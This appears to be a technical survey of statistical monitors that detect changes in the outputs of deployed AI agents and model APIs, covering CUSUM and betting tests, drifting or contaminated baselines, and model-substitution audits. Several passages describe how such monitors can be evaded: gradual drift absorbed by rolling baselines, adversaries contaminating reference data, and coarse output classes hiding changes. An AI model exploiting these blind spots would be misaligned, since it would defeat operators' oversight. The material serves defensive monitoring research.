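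The last assumption is hard to meet for rare classes. If web fetches make up 0.5% of outputs and follow one another only by chance, two in a row occur on average once in 40,000 outputs. A monitor with no record of this pair gives it probability zero and raises an alarm the first time it occurs. The paper uses raw frequencies, but the Laplace estimator for transitions would avoid these zeros, and the proof could probably be adapted to it.

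For high thresholds, the delay is approximately ln γ/(D − λ), where γ sets the threshold and D is the divergence per output of the new chain from the estimated baseline. For the agent that starts to choose at random, suppose λ is 0.1, the baseline estimate is accurate and the required run length is one million. Then ln γ is about 16.8, and the formula gives a delay of 41 outputs. The code must also learn two transition probabilities, which brings the delay to roughly 50 outputs, compared with 27 when P and Q are known.

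The run-length guarantee is weaker than Malik's. It can't exceed 1/(2ε₀), where ε₀ is the probability that the training sample is misleading, while the limit for i.i.d. outputs was 1/ε₀. The factor of two comes from the general theorem used for dependent streams. The paper contains no simulations, so we can't tell from it how far actual run lengths and delays differ from these formulas.

### Predictions conditioned on the past

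A monitor can also remove the dependence before it applies a threshold. In the two-class example with r = 0.8, each output switches from read to edit, or back, with probability 0.1, whatever came before. Switches are therefore independent even though the reads and edits aren't, and the monitor can track the share of switches with i.i.d. limits. For 1,000 outputs, these limits are 10% plus or minus 2.8 points. If the agent starts to choose at random, the share rises to 50%.

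The same idea works for more complicated streams. Before each output, the monitor predicts its distribution from everything so far. It then scores the output and subtracts the score's expected value under the prediction. If the prediction is correct, this difference averages zero given the past, so it is uncorrelated with all earlier differences. Correlation between outputs therefore no longer inflates the variance. Industrial statisticians took up this approach decades ago. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites a 1995 study by Runger, Willemain and Prabhu of CUSUM charts applied to residuals, the differences between observations and predictions.

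Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use conditional predictions to check whether a probabilistic model of a system still matches the real one. ("Alignment" here means agreement between model and system, not between an AI and human values.) One of their scores is the Brier score, the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, which counts as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The monitor reports an interval for the average expected score so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ every interval it ever reports is correct. After n outputs the interval extends on each side of the observed average by

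[√(2.13·V·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g] / n, where g = 2 ln(π ln V/√6) + ln(2/δ).

V is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. σ is the range of the score, which is 2 for the Brier score. For the guarantee to hold, the score must be bounded and the prediction must not affect the true distribution, but the stream needn't be stationary or a Markov chain.

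For the agent with r = 0.8, a correct model predicts a switch with probability 0.1. The Brier score is 0.02 when the agent doesn't switch and 1.62 when it does, averaging 0.18. With δ = 1%, the interval is about 0.18 ± 0.10 after 1,000 outputs and 0.18 ± 0.025 after 10,000. If the agent starts choosing at random after 10,000 outputs, the average score on new outputs rises to 0.82. But the monitor averages over the whole history, so the interval takes roughly 400 more outputs to exclude 0.18. For an operator who wants fast detection, applying CUSUM or a betting method to the predictions is a better choice.

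Henzinger and colleagues tested a version that compares two models on eight Markov chains from a benchmark suite for PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems. When they replaced each transition probability by its reciprocal and rescaled them, the monitor identified the altered model as worse than the true one after an average of 29 to 52 observations. When they added a little random noise instead, it needed 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three.

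### Betting against a range of predictions

A learned baseline is always slightly wrong, so a monitor that tests whether outputs match it exactly will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) therefore uses a baseline model that gives a set of acceptable distributions for the next output after each history. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets on each output, and every bet is fair or unfavourable under all the distributions in the set. It raises an alarm when it has 1/α units. As long as the true distribution stays within the set, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however the outputs depend on one another.

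In one example, an agent moves along a line of cells. Under the model, a move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. The monitor multiplies its money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure, so even at a success rate of 0.85 the average multiplier is 0.995. If the true success rate is 0.95, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.045 per move, and the monitor reaches 20 units, the threshold for α = 5%, after about 67 moves.

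The delay depends heavily on the choice of bets. In a longer version of the example, a wind that the model omits makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. The agent moves left 90% of the time. A monitor given the true probabilities would need about 130 steps on average. One that learned separate probabilities for every cell and direction needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind again in each cell. A monitor that used only the predicted probabilities of the outcomes needed about 1,200, and one that also used the agent's position needed about 350.

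The monitor that uses only predicted probabilities detects nothing if the agent moves left and right equally often. Moves then succeed 75% of the time overall, as the model predicts, because the errors in the two directions cancel. A monitor that checked only how often a coding agent's most likely next step occurred would have the same weakness. An output monitor that bet separately on every pair of classes would avoid this weakness but learn slowly. Sharing evidence between related classes, such as all those that use the network, might be a reasonable compromise.

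Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that makes many such bets in parallel. They prove that the logarithm of its money falls behind that of the best single bet by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of outputs. They tested it on 925 combinations of simulated environment and model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. When the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5%. When the model was wrong and a monitor given the true probabilities could detect the error, the new monitor missed it in 5.0% of runs. A monitor that scored each output by its predicted probability missed it in 15.8%, and the one that learned every transition separately missed it in 21.5%.

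These monitors test whether the model was right from the start, so they can be slow to detect a later change. During a long normal period, a monitor's money may shrink to almost nothing, and it must regain that money before it can raise an alarm. Adding one unit of money before each output, as in the CUSUM proof, would prevent this and guarantee an average run length of at least 1/α.

### Testing whether outputs are i.i.d.

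Before relying on i.i.d. thresholds, an operator can test whether the outputs are i.i.d., but betting on one output at a time doesn't work. Suppose the monitor bets on a yes/no stream and multiplies its money by a after a no and by b after a yes. If the probability of a yes is p, the average multiplier is (1 − p)a + pb. The monitor doesn't know p, so this average must be at most 1 for every p. Values of p near 0 require a ≤ 1, and values near 1 require b ≤ 1, so the money can never increase. Past outputs don't help, because every finite record is possible for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

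Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove a more general version of this in *Testing exchangeability* (2021). A nonnegative supermartingale is a quantity that never falls below zero and, given the past, never increases on average from one step to the next. They show that a process that is a nonnegative supermartingale for every i.i.d. stream is also one for every yes/no stream, so a test based on it has no power against any kind of dependence.

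The solution is to judge the whole record at once. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time, although it may increase on average at some individual steps. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. Ramdas and colleagues construct one by dividing the probability of the record under a mixture of Markov chains by its probability under the best i.i.d. distribution in hindsight:

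Rₙ = ½ · K(N₀₀, N₀₁) · K(N₁₀, N₁₁) / [(N₀/n)^N₀ · (N₁/n)^N₁],

K(a, b) = Γ(a + ½) Γ(b + ½) / (π Γ(a + b + 1)).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses, N₀₁ is the number of times a yes immediately followed a no, and so on. Γ is the gamma function. K(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the KT estimator assigns to a sequence of *a* noes and *b* yeses, so the numerator applies one KT estimator to the outputs that follow a no and another to those that follow a yes. The ½ is the probability assigned to the first output.

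The test controls false alarms because the best distribution in hindsight gives the record at least as much probability as the true p does, so Rₙ is never larger than the same ratio with the true p in the denominator. That ratio is the wealth of a gambler making fair bets, so its expected value is 1. The guarantee also covers all exchangeable streams, because every infinite exchangeable yes/no stream is a mixture of i.i.d. ones.

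For a stream that strictly alternates, Rₙ is 34 after ten outputs, enough to reject exchangeability at α = 5%. In general, ln Rₙ grows at a rate of r* per output, where r* is the entropy of the class frequencies minus the entropy of the next output given the current one. This rate is positive unless the next output is independent of the current one. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the test eventually rejects, with probability 1, for every first-order Markov chain that isn't i.i.d. and can't get stuck in one class.

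Learning the two transition probabilities reduces the evidence by about ln n nats, so weak dependence takes longer to detect. For the symmetric two-class chain at α = 5%, the test needs roughly 25 outputs when r is 0.8, 400 when r is 0.2, and 9,000 when r is 0.05. But weak dependence also raises the false-alarm rate less. At r = 0.05, an alarm with a nominal rate of 0.27% has an actual rate of about 0.43%.

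The test extends to more classes but becomes much less sensitive. With ten equally common classes and 10,000 outputs, it has to learn ten sets of frequencies from 1,000 outputs each. The KT estimator's worst-case regret from learning them is 285 nats, compared with about 9 for a yes/no stream. It is probably better to start with a few yes/no questions, such as whether each output uses the network.

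The first-order test can also miss longer patterns. If a stream repeats 0011 forever, each output is followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, so Rₙ tends to zero even though the last two outputs determine the next one. Ramdas and colleagues therefore also average tests for chains of every order, with weights proportional to 1/m² for order m. The second-order test gets a weight of 0.15, so the average needs at most 1.9 nats more evidence than that test alone.

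I.i.d. thresholds may be unsuitable even for a stream that passes the test. The agent described earlier works either for a customer who never needs the web or for one whose work needs it in 1% of outputs. Its stream is exchangeable, so the test has no power against it. A monitor that expects web fetches in 0.5% of outputs would allow between 29 and 71 in a window of 10,000, but the agent makes either none or about 100, so the alarm would go off in nearly every window.

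For a coding agent, the test would usually reject exchangeability soon after deployment, because normal work has an order. For this reason, Kurečka and colleagues consider exchangeability tests generally unsuitable for monitoring sequential behaviour. The test is more useful on a sequence that should be i.i.d. if the monitor's model is correct, such as the record of switches in the two-class example. If that record is dependent, the model has missed some of the ways the agent's outputs depend on earlier ones, and the limits on the share of switches are unreliable.

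## Baselines that drift or start out wrong

The distribution of a stream's normal outputs can also change. Xie mentions changes in the users, the documents that a retrieval system supplies, the available tools and the refusal rules, as well as updates to the model itself. After any of these, the old counts bias the monitor's estimates. Suppose a coding agent has made 10,000 tool calls, 1.5% of them network commands, when its customer moves to a cloud service and the normal share rises to 6%. After another 10,000 calls, the monitor's estimate is only 3.75%, and it takes 80,000 calls after the move to reach 5.5%.

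### Three ways to count

The monitor can give less weight to old outputs, either by dropping them after a fixed time or by letting them fade. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, describe both methods for classifiers that learn from counts. For an output monitor, the rules are:

| Baseline | Update when an output in class j arrives | What the monitor stores |
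|---|---|---|
| All history | Add 1 to the count of class j | k counts |
| Sliding window | Add 1 to the count of class j, and subtract 1 from the class of the output that leaves the window | k counts and the last W outputs |
| Exponential forgetting | Multiply every count by a factor f below 1, then add 1 to the count of class j | k counts |

In each case the monitor then adds a constant to every count and normalises, as before.

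With an exponential forgetting factor f, the total count levels off at 1/(1 − f), as *aHUGIN* (2013) notes for a system that learns the probabilities in causal networks. Setting f = (W − 1)/(W + 1) gives the same sampling error as a window of W outputs, and the same average age of outputs, (W + 1)/2 steps. For W = 500, f is 0.996 and the total count is about 250, half the window's, so adding 1/2 to each count has about the same effect as adding 1 to each of the window's counts.

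The two methods differ most after an abrupt change. After 500 steps, a window of 500 contains only new outputs, while the matching forgetting rule still gives the old outputs 14% of the weight. However, forgetting needs no buffer. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) makes the same comparison for an anomaly detector, and calls adaptation with any fixed window or rate "blind" because it does not depend on evidence of change.

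Some compression programs apply forgetting directly to probabilities, multiplying each one by f and then adding 1 − f to that of the class that occurred. The update in *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback* is the same when the step size is constant. Without a lower limit, the estimate for a rare class can fall far too low between occurrences. With f = 0.99, a run of 500 outputs without a web fetch reduces an estimate of 0.005 to 0.00003. The next fetch then has a surprisal of 10.3 nats, even though such a run has about an 8% chance of occurring when the true rate is still 0.005.

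Mattern (2015), in *On Probability Estimation by Exponential Smoothing*, bounds this rule's extra log-loss on yes/no streams relative to a predictor that divides the stream into s segments and uses the best fixed distribution in each. If f suits the stream's length n and the rule starts from equal probabilities, the extra loss is at most about s(2.57√n + 0.7) nats. For the earlier stream of 500 reads followed by 500 edits, this bound is 164 nats. The Laplace predictor with all-history counts loses 696 nats on that stream, even though its regret against a single fixed distribution is only 3.2 nats.

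### Choosing the length of the window

A longer window makes the estimates less noisy but more outdated. A simple model of this trade-off assumes that outputs are independent and that their distribution moves steadily in one direction. For small differences, KL divergence is about half a weighted sum of their squares, so the divergence between output distributions m steps apart is about v²m²/2, where v measures the speed of the drift.

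A window of W outputs has two sources of error. The sampling error is about (k − 1)/(2W), as for any sample of that size. The other is lag. The outputs in the window are W/2 steps old on average, so the window estimates the distribution as it was W/2 steps ago. Substituting m = W/2 into v²m²/2 gives v²W²/8, and the total is

error ≈ (k − 1)/(2W) + v²W²/8.

The derivative with respect to W is −(k − 1)/(2W²) + v²W/4. It is zero when

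W³ = 2(k − 1)/v².

For k = 10 and v = 0.001, the best window is about 262 outputs and the error is about 0.026 nats, of which 0.017 comes from sampling and 0.009 from lag. Halving the window raises the error to 0.036 nats, and doubling it raises the error to 0.043.

This is fast drift. In 341 outputs, the distribution moves 0.058 nats, as far as the coding agent moved when it quadrupled its network use. The table shows other speeds for ten classes:

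| Speed v | Outputs until drift reaches 0.058 nats | Best window W | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 56 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 341 | 262 | 0.026 |
| 0.0001 | 3,400 | 1,216 | 0.0055 |
| 0.00001 | 34,000 | 5,646 | 0.0012 |

If the distribution keeps drifting, more data can't reduce the error below the values in the last column. The figures are approximate because the sampling formula assumes many observations in every class, but a window of 262 outputs contains only one or two web fetches on average. Correlation between outputs would lengthen the best window, making it about twice as long with a variance factor of 9, as in the agent that tends to repeat reads and edits.

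The cube-root rule isn't peculiar to this model. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step, the best window is of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). No method can improve on that order in the worst case. (KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so the error in nats scales as the two-thirds power of the speed.)

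An operator rarely knows how fast the distribution is drifting, and can't measure the drift directly because each step provides only one output from that step's distribution. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing windows of recent outputs. The algorithm starts with a window of size r = 1 and compares the estimate from the last r outputs with the estimate from the last 2r. If the two differ by no more than sampling error could explain, it doubles r and repeats the comparison. Otherwise, it stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound achievable with the drift known.

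Mazzetto's later version doesn't require the number of classes as an input, so it also works when an agent gains new tools. It calculates sampling error from the frequencies in the window instead of the number of classes. For an agent that has 1,000 tools but uses ten of them with the coding agent's frequencies, this makes the main term of the sampling bound about eleven times smaller. However, the algorithm's constants are very conservative. With a failure probability of 1%, it would never shorten this agent's window below 4,096 outputs, because for shorter windows the required difference between estimates exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Running several windows in parallel, as Halme and colleagues do to estimate the distribution after a change, may be more practical for a monitor.

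Faster drift also favours simpler models. Zaidi and colleagues tested three classifiers of increasing complexity on simulated streams of 5,000 examples. Under fast drift, with the best window for each, the simplest classifier had the lowest error rate (25%, against 34% and 36%). Under slow drift, it had the highest (2.9%, against 1.6% and 1.5%). When drift was fast, the simplest classifier did best with a short window, but the other two did better with longer ones. No window let those two estimate the drifting probabilities well enough, but a long one improved their estimates of the stable probabilities.

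Designers of output monitors face the same choice. A first-order Markov chain with ten classes has 90 free probabilities instead of 9. At v = 0.001, its best window is therefore about 565 outputs and its error is 0.12 nats, twice the size of the coding agent's change. A monitor that records only whether each output uses the network would have an error of at most 0.006 nats.

### Slow change becomes normal

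A baseline that adapts to legitimate change also adapts to harmful change. In the model above, the divergence of the current outputs from a rolling baseline of the last W outputs stays at v²W²/8, while their divergence from the original distribution reaches v²t²/2 after t outputs.

Suppose the coding agent's distribution moves evenly from p to q over 100,000 outputs, which takes about three weeks at 200 an hour. By the end it is 0.058 nats from where it started. But a rolling baseline with a window of 1,000 outputs never lags the current distribution by more than 0.0000024 nats, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the window's sampling error. A monitor that compares outputs only with this baseline would almost certainly miss the drift.

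With a sliding reference window, even an abrupt change is detectable only until the changed data fills the window. Helm and colleagues prove this for control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement is too many standard deviations from the average of a reference window. If the window holds the last w measurements and the average of new measurements shifts permanently, the alarm probability can exceed the false-alarm rate only during the next w steps. After that, the window contains only shifted data, so the new level becomes the baseline.

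CUSUM has a similar problem if its baseline comes from a recent window, since it can accumulate evidence only while the change is entering the window. For the coding agent, when a share x of the window comes from q, each output adds D(q‖(1 − x)p + xq) to the CUSUM total on average. This falls from 0.058 nats at x = 0 to zero at x = 1, and averages 0.0154 nats over that range. A window of W outputs therefore gives a total of about 0.0154W nats, or 4 nats when W = 262. For the total to reach a threshold of 13.8 nats on average, the window needs about 900 outputs, even if the monitor uses the exact q. With v = 0.001, a window that long would have a lag error of 0.10 nats, which is larger than the change it was meant to detect.

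### A fixed reference beside the rolling one

The obvious remedy is to also measure divergence from a second, fixed baseline taken from an early period. In the three-week example, this divergence grows to 0.058 nats, and CUSUM would detect it long before the three weeks end.

A large fixed reference sample also helps detect single odd outputs, because it raises the cap that Laplace smoothing puts on surprisal. With a window of 262 outputs, the cap stays at ln 272 = 5.6 nats however long the monitor runs, so no output can reach an alarm threshold of 9.21 nats.

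A fixed reference can't distinguish harmful change from legitimate change. Suppose the normal share of network outputs rises from 2% to 3% because the agent has new customers. A CUSUM monitor that compares a good rolling prediction with the old baseline gains about 0.0022 nats per output. It reaches its threshold of 13.8 after roughly 6,200 outputs, although that threshold guaranteed an average run length of a million outputs under the old baseline. If the operator resets the total but keeps the reference, the alarm goes off about every 31 hours.

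Helm and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off by simulating five agents that exchange answers. In one version, the agents favour recent memories and replace outdated answers. In the other, they keep their first answers, and on questions whose correct answers change, their accuracy soon falls to about 20%, no better than guessing. Drift in the first version is therefore a sign that the agents are working properly.

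The monitor reduces all the agents' answers at each step to one number. The fixed chart described earlier, whose limits were set from steps 100 to 300, kept raising alarms as the agents learned, while a chart with limits set from the previous 200 steps raised few. But Helm and colleagues found, in simulation and in theory, that an agent whose behaviour changes gradually enough can evade this adaptive chart. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every adversary.

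The evidence for this conjecture is limited. Their proof covers only fixed and adaptive charts and assumes that normal measurements are i.i.d., which they acknowledge isn't true even in their simulation. The agents are simple and all use GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the repeated runs, a short program replaced the language model to save money. The method also fits its summary numbers to the whole record, so each point on the charts depends partly on later data that a live monitor wouldn't have. The basic conflict doesn't depend on these details, though, because no calculation on the outputs alone can separate legitimate drift from harmful drift if both produce the same outputs.

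An operator can reduce false alarms by allowing some departure from the fixed reference. If the monitor subtracts 0.005 nats per output from the CUSUM total, the share of network outputs can rise from 2% to about 3.5% without pushing the total steadily upwards. Detecting a rise to 8% then takes about 290 outputs instead of about 260, given a good prediction of the new share. However, the monitor will by design ignore any lasting change below the allowance.

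For larger changes, someone has to find out why the outputs changed, for example by checking whether the provider has updated the model. Xie suggests that after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. If the operator approves a new reference, it makes sense to keep the original too, because small approved changes can add up to a large one.

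### Contaminated baselines

Whether fixed or rolling, a baseline may contain some of the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to detect. Suppose a share ε of the reference outputs comes from an anomalous distribution q and the rest from p. As the sample grows, the estimate for class i approaches

(1 − ε)pᵢ + εqᵢ,

which differs from pᵢ by ε(qᵢ − pᵢ). Unlike sampling error, this bias doesn't shrink with more data. If 10% of the coding agent's reference outputs come from a compromised copy that makes four times as many network calls, the baseline is 0.0008 nats from the correct one. After about 5,500 outputs, this is larger than the expected sampling error.

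An error of 0.0008 nats seems negligible, but it has a noticeable effect on detection because it is concentrated in the classes that reveal the change. The next table gives the average CUSUM delay for a large reference sample, a threshold of 13.8 and a known q:

| Share of baseline from q | Network commands in baseline | Evidence per output after the change (nats) | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
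| 0 | 1.50% | 0.058 | 240 |
| 1% | 1.55% | 0.056 | 250 |
| 10% | 1.95% | 0.042 | 330 |
| 50% | 3.75% | 0.0095 | 1,460 |
| 100% | 6.00% | 0 | no alarm |

Contamination of 1% has little effect on detecting this kind of change, but it can disable a detector of single odd outputs. Suppose a monitor ranks each new output's surprisal against those of 1,000 reference outputs and flags the output if it ranks in the top 1%. If ten of the reference outputs are anomalies with very high surprisals, a new anomaly slightly less extreme than all ten ranks 11th out of 1,001, or 1.1%, and the monitor doesn't flag it. With a clean reference sample, it might have ranked first. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies rank-based tests of this kind when the reference sample mixes normal data with outliers from a different distribution, and proposes an approximate way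 to remove the outliers.

If the operator knows both ε and q, they can recover p by subtracting εqᵢ from each estimated probability and dividing by 1 − ε. Knowing ε alone gives only a range for each true probability. Suppose 2% of the reference outputs are anomalous, but nobody knows which ones. A shell command with an observed share of 28% has a true share between 26.5% and 28.6%. Network outputs with an observed share of 2% have a true share between 0 and 2.04%, since all of them might be anomalies. The estimates for common classes are therefore usable, but those for rare classes may be entirely wrong.

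A rolling baseline eventually recovers from brief contamination. If an incident produces 100 anomalous outputs, they make up 38% of a 262-output window, but they have all left the window 262 outputs after the incident ends. If the same incident occurs while the monitor is collecting 10,000 outputs for a fixed reference, the anomalous outputs make up only 1% of the sample, but they stay there until someone removes them.

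If the model misbehaves from the first output and never stops, neither kind of baseline helps. Helm and colleagues note a related risk in their own method, that an adversary active during the reference period influences the measurements the monitor later uses to judge everyone's behaviour. The operator can compare the stream with outputs from an earlier version of the model or from other copies doing similar work, but an earlier version may differ for harmless reasons, and other copies don't help if they all share the fault.

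## What monitors of deployed models count and how well they detect

The methods in the earlier sections start from a predefined list of output classes. The choice of classes can matter more than the estimator or the alarm rule, because a monitor can't detect a change in something it doesn't count.

### Finer and coarser classes

Finer classes take longer to learn, roughly in proportion to their number, while coarser ones can hide a change. The data-processing inequality limits what a monitor can see after it merges classes. Suppose a fixed rule sorts outputs into coarser classes and so turns the distributions p and q into p′ and q′. Then

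D(q′‖p′) ≤ D(q‖p).

The evidence per output can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. For a merger of classes 1 and 2, the loss is exactly

(q₁ + q₂) · D(s_q‖s_p),

where s_p and s_q are the proportions in which the merged class divides between its two parts before and after the change. A divergence is never negative, so this proves the inequality for two classes, and a larger merger is a series of such steps.

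In the running example, network commands rise from 1.5% to 6% of outputs and general shell commands fall from 28% to 22%. Suppose the parser doesn't recognise network commands and counts them as general shell commands. The monitor then has one fewer probability to learn, but the merged class falls only from 29.5% to 28%, which contributes 0.28 ln(0.28/0.295) = −0.015 nats. Web fetches still contribute 0.028, so the total divergence is 0.013 nats instead of 0.058, a loss of more than three-quarters of the evidence. With both distributions known and a threshold of 13.8, CUSUM takes about 1,050 outputs to detect the change instead of 240.

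If the parser also counts web fetches in this class, the class makes up 30% of outputs both before and after the change. The divergence is then zero, so no rule based on these frequencies can detect the change, however long it runs.

Merging network commands with web fetches loses no evidence, because both become four times as common. Merging classes keeps all the evidence only if q/p is the same in each class. To choose such mergers, an operator has to guess in advance which changes are worth detecting.

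The inequality also covers a monitor that keeps only the first word of each reply, or only a toxicity score. But it applies to a given stream of prompts, and a monitor that sends its own prompts can use ones on which a small change in the model has a large effect. Most published tests on language models use prompts chosen by the tester. These prompts can't drift, and the tester can send each one in a fresh session, so independence is a more reasonable assumption than for live traffic. However, these tests don't show how the model answers any other prompts.

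### Tokens returned to fixed prompts

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a monitor that tracks only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply. B3IT relies on prompts for which a model's two most probable first tokens are tied.

A language model gives every possible token a score, divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. If the two leading scores differ by δ and other tokens are negligible, the leader's probability at temperature T is

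1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

When two tokens are exactly tied, each has probability 1/2. If an update to the model then opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits, the leading token's probability rises to only 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.001. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity for tied prompts and to zero for all others.

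Exact ties turned out to be common, though they should almost never happen. Rounding and small variations in how servers process requests probably cause them. To find ties, B3IT sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint (one provider's service for one model), it found at least one tied prompt on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

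In theory, the monitor can raise an alarm whenever the old or the new sample contains a token that the other lacks. With small samples this causes many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time. The experiments therefore averaged the total variation distance between old and new answers over five prompts, with 50 old answers and three new ones per prompt. If each prompt has two equally likely tokens, the chance that all five give three identical answers is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

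Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open-weight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They measured detection accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. B3IT reached 0.90 at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only text output reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. These areas average over all thresholds, so an operator can't read a false-alarm rate from them.

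The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They recorded a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This happened on eight endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Two others may be related to another Together AI notice. There is no independent record of what happened on most of the endpoints, so the test doesn't provide false-alarm or miss rates.

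Both samples in B3IT come from controlled queries, and the theory assumes that separate answers are independent. They are only approximately independent, because the variation between answers depends partly on how busy the server is. The method could also miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a faulty server always returned the same one of two tied tokens, a fault of that size would change an even split to 58% and 42%, which B3IT couldn't reliably detect from its 15 daily answers.

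Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a statistic closer to the ten-class monitor. They prompt a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and a parser sorts the replies into those options plus a class for invalid answers. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the counts can reveal whether a reseller has substituted another model. For each prompt, the test compares the reseller's counts with stored counts from a trusted endpoint and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both endpoints behave identically.

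It then converts each p-value to tan((½ − p)π), averages the results, and converts the average back into a single p-value. One p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, so a strong difference on one prompt can still be detected when the other prompts show none.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, with five prompts and 250 requests per test. They report high detection rates at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and estimate that each test costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. But for some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or the sampling settings triggered an alarm. Such an alarm is useful to a customer who wants to know whether behaviour has changed, but is a false alarm for one who suspects fraud. The baseline again comes from controlled queries, and comparing counts this way assumes that repeated requests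 are independent.

### Whole replies compared with a trusted copy

A dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore use prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They send each of 100 prompts once to the provider and 100 times to a local copy of the advertised model.

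The local copy scores all the replies. At each token, it ranks every possible token from most to least probable and records the rank of the one that appears. A reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The test then finds the percentile of the provider's score among those of the 100 local replies. If the two models are identical, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The monitor can therefore pool very different prompts without learning a separate distribution of percentiles for each. A Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly by adding up the squared distances between the sorted percentiles and evenly spaced values.

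In the main experiments, an altered model answered some share of the requests. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over the whole range, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. A test that ignored the replies and raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The scores for the rank-based test were:

| Change | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
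|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored with 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| Weights stored with 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.642 | 0.586 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safety rules | 0.858–0.893 | not tested | 0.892–0.895 |

The test detects a hidden prompt easily, but on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it does no better than chance. The two methods that Zhu and colleagues compared it with didn't reliably detect these versions either.

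The test rejected Llama from two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials, and Gemma from one of them in 31%. When the researchers ran the same three models locally on a different type of graphics processor, the test rejected them in 6% to 9% of trials, so a hardware change may account for a few extra alarms.

The rejection rate for Mistral depended heavily on the choice of statistic. A competing test that compares replies character by character rejected one provider's version in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

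The baseline comes from controlled queries to the local copy, so the test works only for models whose weights are public. The test takes one reply to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts and never continues a conversation, which partly enforces independence between replies.

### Scored behaviour

A monitor can also reduce each output to a score for something the operator cares about. Ackerman and co-authors did this in 2020, before today's chatbots, when they looked for changes in the distribution of a classifier's confidence.

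Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a betting test to scores between 0 and 1. They send each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and score the replies b and b′. The test then multiplies its money by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where φ is a function that a small neural network has learned from earlier replies. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, the two φ terms cancel on average, so the bet is fair. The values of φ stay strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the multiplier positive. As in the earlier betting methods, the test rejects when the money reaches 1/α.

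For example, suppose toxic replies rise from 5% to 15%, and φ is 0.2 for a harmless reply and −0.2 for a toxic one. The money grows by 40% when only the new model's reply is toxic, shrinks by 40% when only the old model's is, and otherwise stays the same. If the two replies are independent given the prompt and all prompts are equally risky, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.026 per prompt on average. The money therefore takes about 115 prompts to grow 20-fold, the threshold for α = 5%. The network also needs some prompts to learn φ.

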